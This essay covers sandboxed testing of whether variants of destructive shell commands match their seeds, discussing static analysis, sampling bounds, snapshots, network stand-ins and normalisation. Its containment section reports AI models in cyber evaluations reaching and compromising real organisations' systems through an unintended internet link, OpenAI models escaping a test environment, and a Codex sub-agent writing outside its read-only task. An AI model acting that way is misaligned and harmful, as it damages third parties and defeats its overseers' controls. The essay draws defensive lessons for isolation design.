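That proof also shows why starting states chosen by hand may need to include files that neither program names. Suppose one program reports an error unless `/a` is an empty directory, and another reports an error unless `/a` is a directory of any kind. They differ only if `/a` contains something, but neither program mentions any file inside it. A search limited to the paths named in the two programs would miss the difference, so Rehearsal adds a file with an invented name. Similarly, `rmdir backups` removes only an empty directory, so it matches `rm -r backups` if the tester starts with `backups` empty.

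The team also tried a prototype that ran the manifests, installing the items in different orders in separate containers and looking at how the file systems changed. It took several hours to check manifests with fewer than ten items, while static analysis, which examines a manifest without running it, took seconds. On 13 real configurations, six of which had ordering mistakes, the finished tool took less than two seconds each. But it took more than two minutes on an artificial case with six unordered steps that all write to the same file, which can run in 720 possible orders.

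This approach limits what Rehearsal can check. It cannot handle shell scripts in Puppet manifests because they can have arbitrary effects on the file system, and the team chose test configurations without any. Many packages also run scripts after installation, and Rehearsal misses the files these create. For a more precise model, Shambaugh and colleagues suggest installing the packages in a sandbox and checking what ends up on the disk, which means the proof would rest on records of actual runs.

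### Scripts written for real systems

*Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* (Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2020) describes tools for analysing shell scripts. Debian is a Linux distribution whose packages include 28,814 scripts that run with full administrator rights when somebody installs, updates or removes software. The tools translate a script into CoLiS, a small language with a precise mathematical meaning, and then use *symbolic execution*, which runs the script on a description of many possible file systems at once. When the script reaches a step that could succeed or fail, the analysis follows both possibilities and records what each requires. It produces a formula that relates the file system before the script runs to the file system afterwards.

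Two such formulas could in principle be compared to see whether two scripts do the same thing, but the team left equivalence of behaviours to future work. They wanted to check a closely related requirement in Debian's rules, that running a script twice should have the same effect as running it once. They found the wording too unclear to formalise, so they compared only exit codes, the numbers a program returns to signal success or failure.

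The analysis also follows loops only up to a bound fixed in advance, and it ignores file permissions, timestamps and programs running in parallel. The translation worked for 77% of the scripts. Of 113,328 installation and removal scenarios, the tools ran 40% completely and another 12% in part. This was still an improvement on an earlier CoLiS interpreter, which passed only 8 of the 161 tests in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019).

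Unsupported commands or options caused 71% of these failures, and scripts that the translator couldn't convert caused another 28%. Endless loops had little to do with them. Only about 2,300 of the scripts contain a `while` loop, 93% of those loops just read through a list of files, and no script uses a recursive function (one that calls itself). So the worst case described by the undecidability proof seldom comes up in ordinary scripts. The usual obstacle is that somebody has to describe exactly what each of a great many commands does.

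### Finding bugs without proving equivalence

Newer tools handle more of the shell language but give weaker guarantees. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues) presents SaSh, which also uses symbolic execution. One of its examples is an updater for Steam, a games platform, that deleted everything its user had permission to delete. The script stored its own directory in a variable and later deleted everything below that directory. If somebody started the script from inside the directory, without a path, the variable was empty and the deletion began at the root of the file system. SaSh follows the branch in which the variable is empty and finds the bug in the 450-line script in 4.8 seconds.

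SaSh found 115 of 116 documented bugs in 61 programs and raised no false alarms on the corrected versions. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that looks for suspicious patterns in a program's text, found 42. ShellCheck also misses a slightly reworded version of the Steam bug and warns about a clearly safe version, the same weakness that makes wording a poor guide to labels.

But a tool can be very good at finding bugs and still be unable to show that two actions match. SaSh goes through most loops only three times, and it does not track what files contain, so if one branch of a script writes "1" to a file and the other writes "2", SaSh merges the branches as equivalent. It also assumes that any command without a description has no effect. Narsipur explains this choice for Shseer, an earlier tool from the same group, in *Statically Analyzing Shell Scripts and Their Effects in Context*, which describes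 Shseer as "a bug finder and not a verification tool". Most real scripts contain custom commands, and the only safe assumption is that such a command could do anything. That assumption would make the analysis nearly useless, so Shseer normally assumes that the command does nothing.

This is sensible for a developer who wants few false alarms, but it would be a serious flaw in an equivalence check, because a deletion by an unknown program would look the same as no change. Shseer has descriptions for only six file utilities. *Caruca* (2025) tries to extract more of them automatically.

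An analysis can also err on the side of caution by overestimating a program's effects. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes an analysis of the scripts in agent skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. The analysis replaces exact values with summaries, so that a file path becomes a pattern and a number becomes a range. It uses these summaries to compute a set that includes every effect the script could have, though the set may also include effects that never happen.

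If the set of possible effects found by the analysis contains no deletion in `backups`, the script cannot delete the backups, whatever state it starts from. No number of test runs could establish this. But the analysis can't show that two actions are equivalent. `rm backups/*.csv` and `rm backups/january.csv` could both receive the summary "may delete `.csv` files in `backups`", even if the first deletes three files and the second deletes one.

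Some provers try to prove equivalence for general programs. *Completely Automated Equivalence Proofs* (2017) presents Pequod, which takes pairs of paths, one through each program, and looks for facts relating their variables. If these facts cover all further paths, Pequod returns "equivalent". If a pair of paths gives different results, it returns "not equivalent". Otherwise, it adds the new facts to those it already has and tries again. This process is not guaranteed to end.

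A failed attempt to prove two programs equivalent does not show that they differ. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) tested formal descriptions, written by language models, of what a program should do. Among those that passed all the test-based criteria, attempts to prove equivalence succeeded for only 31.0%. Some of the rest may have been wrong in ways the tests missed, and others may have been correct but too hard for the prover, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A stronger model would probably prove more of them, but the remaining failures would be just as ambiguous.

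### How much a series of matching runs supports

Most variants that a generator produces fall outside these restricted languages, so the tester has to run them from a sample of starting states. Suppose the tester draws *n* states independently from some collection, and the two actions match from every one. Let *p* be the chance that a state drawn from this collection shows a difference. One draw misses the difference with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* draws miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this falls to 5%:

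*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).*

If *p* were any larger, *n* matches in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for larger samples the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Starting states, all matching | 95% upper bound on the chance of a difference | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | (too few to use) |
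| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the first row, the tester uses a single snapshot. Two actions can match on that snapshot and still differ in almost every other state. We may still be confident about `find backups -delete`, but mostly because we know what `find` does, not because of the run.

The remaining 5% matters when a developer checks many variants. If 1,000 variants each differed from their seeds in 13.9% of the states, about 50 would still match in all 20 runs and keep a label that may be wrong.

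The bound also depends on where the states come from. Repeating a test 300 times from the same snapshot covers only one starting state. The commands `rm backups/*` and `rm backups/*.csv` differ only when the folder contains other kinds of file. If one folder in a hundred does, testing 20 randomly chosen folders misses the difference 82% of the time, and testing 300 misses it about 5% of the time.

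Sampling gives almost no protection against rare triggers, such as an action that behaves differently on one particular date. If a difference appears in one state out of a million, 300 draws have a 0.03% chance of including it. The bound is still correct, since *p* is well below 1%. But *p* applies only to the tester's collection of states, and a state that is rare there may be the normal one on a user's computer. A tester who always started the Steam updater with its full path could have run it thousands of times without losing a file, while a user who started it from its own directory would have hit the bug on the first try.

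## Running every variant from the same starting state

The bound on missed differences holds only if both actions start from the same state. Suppose a tester runs the seed `rm -r backups` and forgets to restore the `project` folder before running the misspelled variant, `rm -r backup`. The variant prints an error and changes nothing. But `backups` is still missing, just as it was after the seed, so comparing the final states gives a false match.

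Comparing lists of changes doesn't help. If an earlier variant has already deleted the backups, `find backups -delete` has nothing to delete, so its list of changes is empty and the tester gets a false mismatch. Most of the procedure exists to prevent errors like these.

### The procedure

```
for each seed action:
    for each starting state:
        build the state from synthetic data
        start the stand-in services
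        confirm that nothing outside the sandbox is reachable
        snapshot = save(files, processes, services)

        first  = run(seed, snapshot)
        second = run(seed, snapshot)
        if first and second differ:
            repair or drop this state, and go to the next

        for each variant of the seed:
            save run(variant, snapshot)
            save run(variant, snapshot)

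run(action, snapshot):
    restore(snapshot)
    confirm that the restored state equals the snapshot
    set the clock, random seed, user and variables
    start recording
    start the action, and stop it after 60 seconds
    freeze every process in the sandbox
    result = read-only copy of files, output and event log
    restore(snapshot)
    return result
```

The synthetic data should make differences between actions visible. If the three files in `backups` had identical contents, an action that copied one over another would leave the contents unchanged, so each file should hold something different. The starting states should also differ from each other. For `rm -r "$TARGET"`, the tester needs at least one state in which the variable holds `backups` and one in which it is empty. In another state, `backups` could be a symbolic link, a small file that points to a directory elsewhere. `rm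 -r backups` and Python's `rmtree` have the same effect on an ordinary folder, but `rm -r` removes the link, while `rmtree` refuses to act on it.

The snapshot must cover every place an action can write to. If the tester restores only `project` after running `mv backups /tmp/old`, the same command gives a different result the second time, because `/tmp/old` already exists and the directory ends up at `/tmp/old/backups`.

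Running processes are part of the state too. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a fast way to save and restore agent sandboxes, explains that if a tester restores only the files, a process that is still running has file contents in memory that are no longer on the disk. If the tester restores only the process, the disk has changes made after the process was saved. For plain file commands, restoring the disk and starting fresh processes is enough. A state that includes a running database needs either a snapshot of both the disk and the process memory or a clean restart of the database for each run.

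Running the seed twice tests the set-up. If two runs of the same command differ, something in the starting state is not fixed, or the record includes details such as timestamps that normalisation should remove. The variants run twice for the same reason, and a variant that matches the seed once and differs once is left unclassified until somebody finds the cause. Two runs won't reliably reveal rare variation, though. If an action behaves differently one time in ten, the two runs disagree only 18% of the time.

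An action can return while a process it started is still writing files. If the tester copies the files first and looks at the processes a moment later, the record may describe a state that never existed. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves and restores an agent's environment, and that freezes all processes in the sandbox before capturing anything. The procedure here does the same, then makes a read-only copy so that the program that later compares the results cannot alter them. The restore at the end of each run protects against a program that reads the sandbox between runs without restoring it first, even though the next run also begins with a restore.

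### What different sandboxes separate

A union file system provides a restorable disk with the least overhead. It shows two directories as one. The lower directory holds the original files, and the upper one starts empty. An action reads the original version of a file until it changes that file. The system then puts the changed version in the upper directory, and later reads go there. When an action deletes a file, the system leaves a marker in the upper directory that hides the original. The upper directory therefore also records which files changed, and the tester can restore the starting state by emptying it and mounting the file system again.

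*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef* presents `ef`, a command that combines a union file system with Linux namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of a resource such as the process list, the users or the network. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues ran 23 test programs with and without `ef`, applied the changes that `ef` had captured, and found that checksums of the whole file tree matched. This is good evidence that a layered file system doesn't alter the results of ordinary programs.

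`ef` can still distort permissions, because a process inside it appears to be the administrator and can write to files marked read-only. If `backups` is write-protected, `rm -r backups` fails for an ordinary user but would succeed inside `ef`. Lamprou and colleagues also designed the tool for accidents and exclude programs that deliberately try to get around it.

A union file system protects only the paths that lead through it. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026), a tool that shows programmers what a shell script does while they write it, runs each version of the script in a layered copy of the disk. Its macOS prototype redirects relative paths such as `backups` to this copy, but it could not make the copy the root of the file system, so full paths still lead to the real files. In such a sandbox, two commands that delete the same files, one by relative path and one by full path, would get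 different verdicts, and the second would delete real data.

Containers combine namespaces with their own file system and limits on what processes may use. But all containers on a machine share one kernel, the central part of the operating system, and a flaw in it can let a program escape. A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own stripped-down kernel, so a program would also have to break out of the software that runs the virtual machine. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, calls containers the weaker boundary for this reason. Prasakis acknowledges that this argument is about design, and the security of a particular product also depends on how well it is built.

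| Mechanism | What it separates | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|
| Union file system | Changes to files | Processes, network, kernel, and any path that bypasses the layers |
| Container | Files, processes, users and network, depending on the settings | The host's kernel and its date and time |
| Small virtual machine | The same, and the kernel | Hardware, folders the tester has shared, and any network the tester has connected |

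Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries. One protects the host computer from the sandbox, and the other controls traffic between the sandbox and the outside world. A virtual machine strengthens the first, but if it has an internet connection, a program inside can still reach other people's computers. A sensible setup for testing hazardous commands gives each worker a small virtual machine with no outside connection and uses a union file system inside it for quick restores.

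### Stand-ins for network services

In a sandbox without a network connection, actions that need a network service fail, and two actions that would have affected the service differently may fail in the same way. Connecting the real service doesn't solve this, because a snapshot of the sandbox doesn't include the service. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that updates a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the sandbox removes the report but doesn't undo the changes to the database.

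Their system avoids this problem by undoing remote changes. For a database, it saves the old rows before each change and notes which rows are new, then reverses the changes in order. It rejects any request that it can't undo. This is useful for an agent doing real work, but less suitable for comparing variants, because the restored database is logically equivalent to the original but may not be identical, and variants running in parallel would still be changing the same database. For that reason, the system does not let a second copy of a sandbox use a service that offers only this kind of undoing.

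A simpler option is to run a *stand-in*, a small program that answers at the service's usual address, inside the sandbox. A stand-in for a mail server, for example, accepts a message, stores it and sends the normal confirmation. Because the stand-in runs inside the sandbox, the snapshot includes it, and each restore empties its mailbox.

Nobody can build a stand-in for every service because, as Horowitz and Heer point out, an arbitrary remote host's response can't be predicted. They propose pausing a script when it makes a network request so that the user can approve the request or supply a reply, but they have not tested this. In a job with thousands of runs, the tester can prepare replies for the services the seeds use and record any other request as "no verdict".

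A stand-in for an external service needs to reply as the real service would. Suppose one variant sends a file store a request to delete a folder, and another sends the same request with the folder's name misspelled. The real service would return an error to the second. If the stand-in confirms every request, any later steps that depend on the reply will run the same way in both cases. The stand-in therefore needs its own list of folders to check each request against.

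The sandbox must also record a request even when it changes nothing. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, build this into a programming language for agents. A program can run in a preview mode where a request to modify a repository has no effect, but the request still counts when the compiler checks what the program is allowed to do. They cite a case in which a Codex sub-agent, assigned a read-only review, saved an unrelated image outside the repository. The repository was unchanged, so checking only the repository would have suggested that the agent had done nothing but read.

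### Clock, randomness, user and time limit

The command `find backups -name '*.csv' -mtime +30 -delete` deletes CSV files that nobody has changed for more than 30 days. It deletes nothing if the tester creates the files today, but it deletes all three if the tester repeats the job from the same snapshot in two months. The tester therefore has to use the same file dates and the same clock time for every run. A virtual machine can have its own clock. In a container, a library such as libfaketime can intercept a program's requests for the time, but it does not work with every program.

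Randomness is harder to control. Many programs accept a random number seed, a starting number that makes their random choices repeatable. Others get random numbers from the kernel and offer no such setting, such as `mktemp`, which creates a file with a random name. Running the seed action twice will expose most of these cases, and normalisation can then handle the harmless ones.

The action should run as a user with the same permissions the agent would have. Running everything as administrator is convenient, but it hides differences that depend on permissions.

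Whether an action finishes within the time limit depends partly on how busy the machine is. An action that takes 40 seconds alone may take more than 60 when 31 others are using the same disk. If a run times out, the tester can repeat it on an idle machine before recording "no verdict".

### What a job costs

Take 50 seed actions with 20 variants each, which makes 1,050 actions including the seeds. With 10 starting states and 2 repeats, there are

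*1,050 × 10 × 2 = 21,000 runs.*

If each run takes 5 seconds, the job needs 105,000 seconds, or about 29 hours, of computing. Spread over 32 workers, it takes about 55 minutes.

Restoring snapshots takes additional time if the 5 seconds cover only the run itself. According to *DeltaBox*, restoring a snapshot with common Linux file-system tools takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The procedure restores twice per run, so 42,000 restores add between 7 minutes and nearly 12 hours of computing time, or between 13 seconds and 22 minutes when split across 32 workers.

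Guo and colleagues report that saving and restoring state added only 1% to 3% to the time their agents needed for administration and database tasks, partly because the system takes its snapshots while the language model is generating its next step. A tester running fixed commands has no such pauses, so saving and restoring would probably take a larger share of the time. But this job needs only 500 snapshots, one for each seed and starting state, and most of its operations are restores.

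Tracing can slow commands down more than isolation does. When `ef` recorded which files a program opened, `rm` took 7.1 times as long as it did without `ef`, and `cp` took 8.3 times as long. Both commands normally finish so quickly that the added delay is small. Even with tracing, they ran 1.6 and 2.2 times faster than in Docker, a widely used container system.

If one run in a hundred hangs until the 60-second limit, the job needs another 3.2 hours of computing. If the tester only needs to know whether a variant is equivalent to its seed, they can save time by dropping the variant at the first reproducible difference.

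The number of starting states is the main limit on what the job can establish. With 10 randomly drawn states that all match, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a difference is 26%. Lowering the bound to 3% takes 100 states, which means 210,000 runs and about 9 hours on 32 workers. A company that trains guard models can afford that much compute. Writing 100 realistic starting states for each seed may take more effort than running them.

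### How a missing restore distorted 4,320 results

τ-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, tests agents that serve simulated customers and change a database on their behalf. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited the function that decides whether an agent has succeeded. This reward function works much like the comparison of two actions:

1. It computes a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it.
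2. It resets the database, carries out a reference solution and computes a second fingerprint.
3. It compares the two and returns a verdict, without restoring the agent's version of the database.

The verdict is correct because the function takes the first fingerprint before the reset. τ-bench's own program uses that verdict and does not read the database again, so its scores were not affected. But Chen's harness scored each episode separately after the session ended. By then the database contained the result of the reference solution, so the function compared the reference with itself. An agent that ended the conversation without changing anything would pass, just as `rm -r backup` matches the seed when nobody has restored the folder.

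Chen assigns the unsafe side effect to τ-bench and the second reading to the harness. Neither would have caused wrong results alone.

Chen could not reproduce the episodes by rerunning the models because the company serving them offered no way to make their output repeatable. But the harness had saved every tool call, so Chen replayed the calls on a clean database. All 33,402 tool replies matched the saved ones. The database was correct in 4,194 of 4,320 episodes according to the original labels, but in 2,883 according to the replay. The success rate, which also depends on what the agent told the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

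The error also affected some agents more than others. Correcting it lowered the four agents' scores by 24 to 34 percentage points and moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third, although the top scores were too close to establish a single winner before or after the correction. For labelled variants, an uneven error like this could be worse than a constant one, because some types of action would get more false matches than others.

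Chen proposes eight checks. Three are controls with a known answer, one of which has two parts, and they carry over directly to shell commands:

| Control for an agent benchmark | The same control for the seed `rm -r backups` |
|---|---|
| An episode that accomplishes nothing must fail | `true`, a command that does nothing, must not match |
| An episode with the right words but without the required changes must fail | `echo rm -r backups` must not match |
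| The reference solution must pass | The seed must match itself |
| An accepted alternative spelling must pass | `rm -r "backups"` must match |

The other five checks concern the state. Scoring must not change it, and scoring twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state. The order in which episodes are scored must not matter. If the scoring function crashes, it must restore the state and report the error. When a session ends, the environment must still hold what the agent left, with no further actions added to its record.

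To test the checks, Chen planted seven kinds of faults in the scoring functions for τ-bench's two settings and for a small artificial one. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faulty versions that behaved measurably differently from the original. The control with the do-nothing episode was the most useful because, for three of the seven kinds, it caught faults that every other check missed. It is probably the best choice for a tester who adds only one check.

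In all three misses, the fault was a scoring function that hides its own errors. The check for crashes therefore found no crash and reported "not applicable" when it should have raised an alarm. A tester should investigate checks that report "not applicable" as well as those that fail. Chen wrote the faults, so the detection rate is weak evidence of how well the checks would catch faults nobody has thought of.

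The method could not be used on a second benchmark because an outside program could not construct the correct final state. Comparing two commands avoids this problem because the tester can produce the reference state by running the seed command. InterCode, a benchmark for shell commands, had a faulty reset script, so faulty resets are not unique to τ-bench.

### Containment

The sandbox has to keep hazardous commands from reaching real systems, starting with the first run. Replaying the commands later can correct a scoring error, but it can't undo what a command did to a real system.

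Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company asked its Claude models to break into fictional targets. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was reachable because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the environments. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In one case, 15 real systems installed malicious software that a model had published.

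Anthropic found these runs in July 2026 by reviewing 141,006 runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown vulnerability, whereas Anthropic's used a connection that somebody had left open. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything. A later assessment by Anthropic adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first review had missed.

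Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the set-up, because the models appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. In the later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It found that the models tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real, and that they acted recklessly. But it still says the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

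The tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. In Prasakis's terms, this setup had the boundary that protects the host's owner but not the one that protects everyone else.

Comparing fixed commands is less dangerous than running an agent, because a fixed command doesn't switch to another target when its first attempt fails. But a generator may have written a thousand of these commands without anybody reading them, and the seed commands were chosen because they do harm. If one variant contains the address of a real server and the sandbox has an open network connection, running that variant can harm the server.

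Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs while they ran, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. This procedure includes the check for internet access, which the tester has to run from inside the sandbox because a "network off" setting may be wrong, as the prompt was. The tester tries to reach an outside machine they control, both directly and through any proxy, name server or software mirror that the sandbox can use. Every attempt should fail. During the job, a monitor outside the sandbox should stop all workers if it detects any outgoing traffic. The sandbox should also contain no real passwords or keys, so that a command that does reach the internet can't leak them.

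## Recording and comparing changes to files, processes and network traffic

Each run leaves the action's output, a log of events and a read-only copy of the files. A program turns these records into two lists of changes and compares the lists to decide whether a variant matches its seed.

### Files

For files, the tester takes an inventory of the disk before and after the run. On Linux, the `find` utility can print the path, type, permissions and owner of everything below a directory, the number of names each file has, and the target of each symbolic link. Another utility, `sha256sum`, computes a *hash* of each file, a short fingerprint of its contents. Identical contents always give the same hash, and different contents practically never do, so a program can compare files by their hashes alone. The inventory of `project` might look like this, with an invented user and shortened, invented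 hashes:

```
path                   type  mode  owner  names  hash
report.txt             file  644   dana   1      9f2c41
backups                dir   755   dana   -      -
backups/january.csv    file  644   dana   1      41d07e
backups/february.csv   file  644   dana   1      c8835a
backups/march.csv      file  644   dana   1      07be96
```

The next step is to subtract one inventory from the other. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this for databases. They test agents on copies of four office services, including Slack and the file store Box, and save every table before and after a task. From the two versions they compute three sets:

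- added rows, which exist only afterwards
- deleted rows, which existed only before
- modified rows, which have the same identifying key in both versions but different contents.

The same definitions work for files if the path is the key. A moved file then appears as one deletion and one addition, and the matching hashes show that the two are a single move.

Hashes also give a simple measure of lost data. Let *H*(before) be the set of all hashes in the first inventory and *H*(after) the set in the second. The lost contents are

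*H(before) \ H(after)*,

meaning the hashes that no observed file has any more. This covers overwriting as well as deletion. After `echo draft > report.txt`, the path `report.txt` still exists, but the hash `9f2c41` is gone.

Permissions and owners need their own columns because an action can change them without changing any contents. For example, `chmod 777 backups` lets every user on the machine add and remove files in the folder. The number of names distinguishes `cp` from `ln`, but it doesn't show which names belong to the same file. The file system identifies each file by an inode number, and two names with the same number are hard links to one file. These numbers can differ between runs, so the tester should record which names share a number and discard the number itself.

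Hashing a whole disk after every run would be slow. A union file system keeps every changed file in its upper directory, so only those files need new hashes.

### Processes

The `ps` command lists the processes running at a given moment. Comparing the lists from before and after a run shows which services the action stopped and which programs it left running. The comparison doesn't show short-lived programs such as `rm`, which usually finishes within milliseconds. To record those, the tester needs to take a trace, for example with `strace -f`, which logs the system calls of a program and every process it starts. A useful record of a process contains the command and its arguments, the user, the parent process, and the exit code.

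Much of the process record should not count toward the verdict. The seed starts `rm`, the first variant starts `find`, and the second starts `python3`. If program names had to match, any variant that used a different program would be a mismatch. The processes still running at the end are more informative. Suppose a variant deletes `backups` and leaves a program running that deletes the folder every hour. Its file changes are the same as the seed's, but a user who restores the folder will lose it again.

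### Network traffic

For each message, the tester records the destination, the direction and the content. The direction matters because downloading a file from a server and uploading one to it involve the same two machines, but only the upload can disclose the user's data. The tester also records requests to look up a server's address, since they leave the machine too.

`tcpdump` captures network packets and shows where they are going, but most traffic is encrypted, so it usually can't show what they contain. A stand-in service receives the requests itself, so it can decrypt each one and write it to a log, provided the sandbox trusts a certificate that the tester has created for the stand-in.

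Pysklo and colleagues route all traffic from their sandbox to their copies of the four services. Each copy keeps its data in a database, so the three sets of rows show what a request changed. They assume that a service's internal side effects, such as notifications, don't matter because the agent never sees them. This is reasonable for grading office work, but a safety comparison could miss real harm, because sharing a folder may send an email to somebody outside the company. Copies used for safety tests should therefore also log the messages that the real service would have sent.

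### What the final state leaves out

Some events, most commonly file reads, leave no difference between the two inventories. File systems keep a last-access time, but Linux normally updates it only about once a day unless the file has changed, so it's a poor record of reads.

Failed attempts also leave no changes to compare. If `backup` doesn't exist, `rm -r backup` leaves the disk in the same state as `true`, the command that does nothing. A trace distinguishes the two commands because it shows `rm` looking for `backup` and getting the error "no such file". This can matter when the failure depends on the sandbox, since a deletion that fails there for lack of permission would succeed on a machine where the user has it.

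Changes that an action later undoes disappear as well, so only the trace can show that a private folder was briefly open to everyone.

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, combine both kinds of record. They study agents that modify their own harness, for example by changing settings or adding tools. Each modification comes with a declaration of the parts it affects. The system doesn't rely on the declaration, and computes the effects itself:

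*effects = snapshot difference ∪ effects seen in the execution trace*

The system rejects the modification if the declaration omits any of these effects. The team tested this on 300 modifications whose declarations each left out at least one affected part. The system detected all 300 omissions and raised no alarm on 300 matching declarations that were complete.

If we treat the 300 omissions as a random sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate. But every omitted part belonged to the state the system models, such as settings, tools and sandboxed files. A comparison covering all of this state ought to find any change within it, so the result mainly confirms that the code works as intended. Sah and colleagues note that the result does not extend to operating-system processes or network state outside the model.

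A final-state check can miss changes that are later undone. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of how well models call tools. After each user request, BFCL compares the state of its simulated services with the state that a reference solution produces, so a model that deletes a file and recreates it gets the same score as one that never touched it.

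Kovalenko and Redchych replayed logged conversations, saved the state after every call, and counted destructive calls that the reference solution did not contain. Some conversations that had passed BFCL's own check contained such calls. When these conversations counted as failures, the highest-ranked of 11 open models lost 14.5 percentage points, although the order of the models hardly changed.

Saving the state after every call is a good compromise for tool calls, which usually make one change each. A shell command such as `find backups -delete` makes several changes within one call, so it still needs a trace.

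### Normalisation and its two errors

Raw records of the same command almost always differ between runs. Times and process numbers change, temporary files get new random names, and a listing may change order. Normalisation removes such differences before the comparison. To do this, *EvoUndo* sorts the keys of settings, replaces changeable identifiers with fixed placeholders, and compares files by their hashes while ignoring timestamps and inode numbers.

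Each distinct value should have its own placeholder, used wherever that value appears. If an action writes to `/tmp/tmp.k3Qz` and then reads from it, both mentions can become `TEMP1`, and a second temporary file would become `TEMP2`. If every temporary name became `TEMP`, an action that read back the file it had written would look the same as one that read a different temporary file.

Sorting a file inventory before comparing it is safe because the order of its entries has no meaning, but sorting requests to a service can hide a difference in order that changes the result.

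Too little normalisation causes false mismatches. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill a database column with the growth rates of countries' gross national product. The agent stored them as fractions, such as 0.0441, while the reference stored percentages, such as 4.41. The evaluation script compared the values as text and found no match for any of 178 countries. Multiplying the agent's values by 100 made all 178 match.

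A rule that ignores factors of 100 would fix this column, but if applied everywhere, it would also treat payments of $5 and $500 as the same. Such rules should therefore apply only to particular fields.

Too much normalisation causes false matches. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo et al., 2027) describes an agent asked to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent set the option to the text "False" instead of the value False. The software treats any non-empty text as true, so the automatic reply stayed on. The call returned no error, and the agent reported success. A program that converts all values to text before comparing them would miss this error, because the correct and incorrect settings differ only in whether False is stored as a value or as text.

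Strict comparison of types can also cause errors. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) describes a database task in which a checker rejected correct amounts because the database returned them as decimal numbers and the checker accepted only two other number types. The sensible rule is to treat two types as equal if the program that uses the value does.

Exact comparison doesn't suit free text, because two people can describe the same problem in different words. *OfficePrism* therefore removes 24 free-text fields during normalisation and leaves them out of the exact comparison. For the 104 tasks that write Chinese free text, a language model checks the wording for invented facts, missing values and the wrong intent. This check is looser and depends on the model's judgement.

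*VeriEvolve* also provides a small test of how well different rules separate errors from harmless differences. The system writes a checking program for each task and uses it to improve an agent. On 21 file-handling tasks, these programs accepted the final result of a weaker model, GLM-5.2, but the benchmark's own verifier found that three of the results were wrong. Li and colleagues then compared each result with the one that a stronger model, Claude, had produced for the same task. They tried five rules for when a difference should raise a flag:

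| Difference that raises a flag | Wrong results caught | Correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference | 3 of 3 | 10 of 18 |
| Any difference except line breaks alone | 2 of 3 | 10 of 18 |
| File contents, except line breaks alone | 1 of 3 | 9 of 18 |
| Missing, extra or empty items | 1 of 3 | 3 of 18 |
| Missing items only | 1 of 3 | 1 of 18 |

Ignoring line breaks when comparing files can hide an error. In one task the text had to match exactly, and the line break at the end of the file was the error. In this test, ignoring line breaks allowed a wrong result to pass and prevented no false alarms.

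The catch rates are very uncertain because they are based on only three wrong results. False alarms are probably also more frequent here than they would be for shell commands, because two agents can complete an open-ended task correctly and produce different files, while a faithful variant of `rm -r backups` can differ much less in its result.

### Running the seed against itself

Any differences between the seed's two runs from the same snapshot are noise. The tester can write a rule for each difference and repeat the runs until the records agree, then use a further set of runs to measure the remaining noise. If one in 20 repeats still differs from the first run, roughly one in 20 faithful variants will fail the comparison because of noise.

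Sah and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 300 additional controls in which thread numbers, timestamps and memory addresses varied, and their normalisation produced no false alarms.

Repeating an action doesn't reveal side effects that occur on every run. For example, some Python installations save compiled copies of their library modules when a program first uses them. Each run starts from a restored snapshot, so the Python variant could create these extra files every time, while `rm` never does. The results of the two actions would then differ, even though repeated runs of each action match. The tester can avoid this by running Python once before taking the snapshot.

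A value that changes from run to run may still be important. For example, a seed that sets a new random password produces a different one in each of its two runs. If the tester ignored that field because it differs, the comparison would accept a variant that sets an empty password. It's better to replace the value with a description, such as "random, 16 characters", which an empty password doesn't fit.

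Every new rule could erase something that matters, so Chen's controls with known answers need to be rerun after each change. If a rule erases too much, even `true`, a command that does nothing, may match the seed.

### The running example

The following table compares the seed with the first four variants. The starting state is the `project` folder as described, with no `old` directory in `/tmp`. Both observation sets include processes left running, network requests and the files in `project`, and the second also includes the files in `/tmp`. None of the five actions leaves a process running or sends a network request.

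The raw records differ in their times and process numbers, and `find` and `rm` may delete the three files in a different order. All but the misspelled command also update the modification time of `project`. Normalisation removes these details and leaves the following changes:

| Action | Changes in `project` | Changes in `/tmp` | Verdict with `project` only | Verdict with `/tmp` included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
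| Seed: `rm -r backups` | `backups` and its three files deleted | None | (reference) | (reference) |
| 1: `find backups -delete` | The same four deletions | None | Same | Same |
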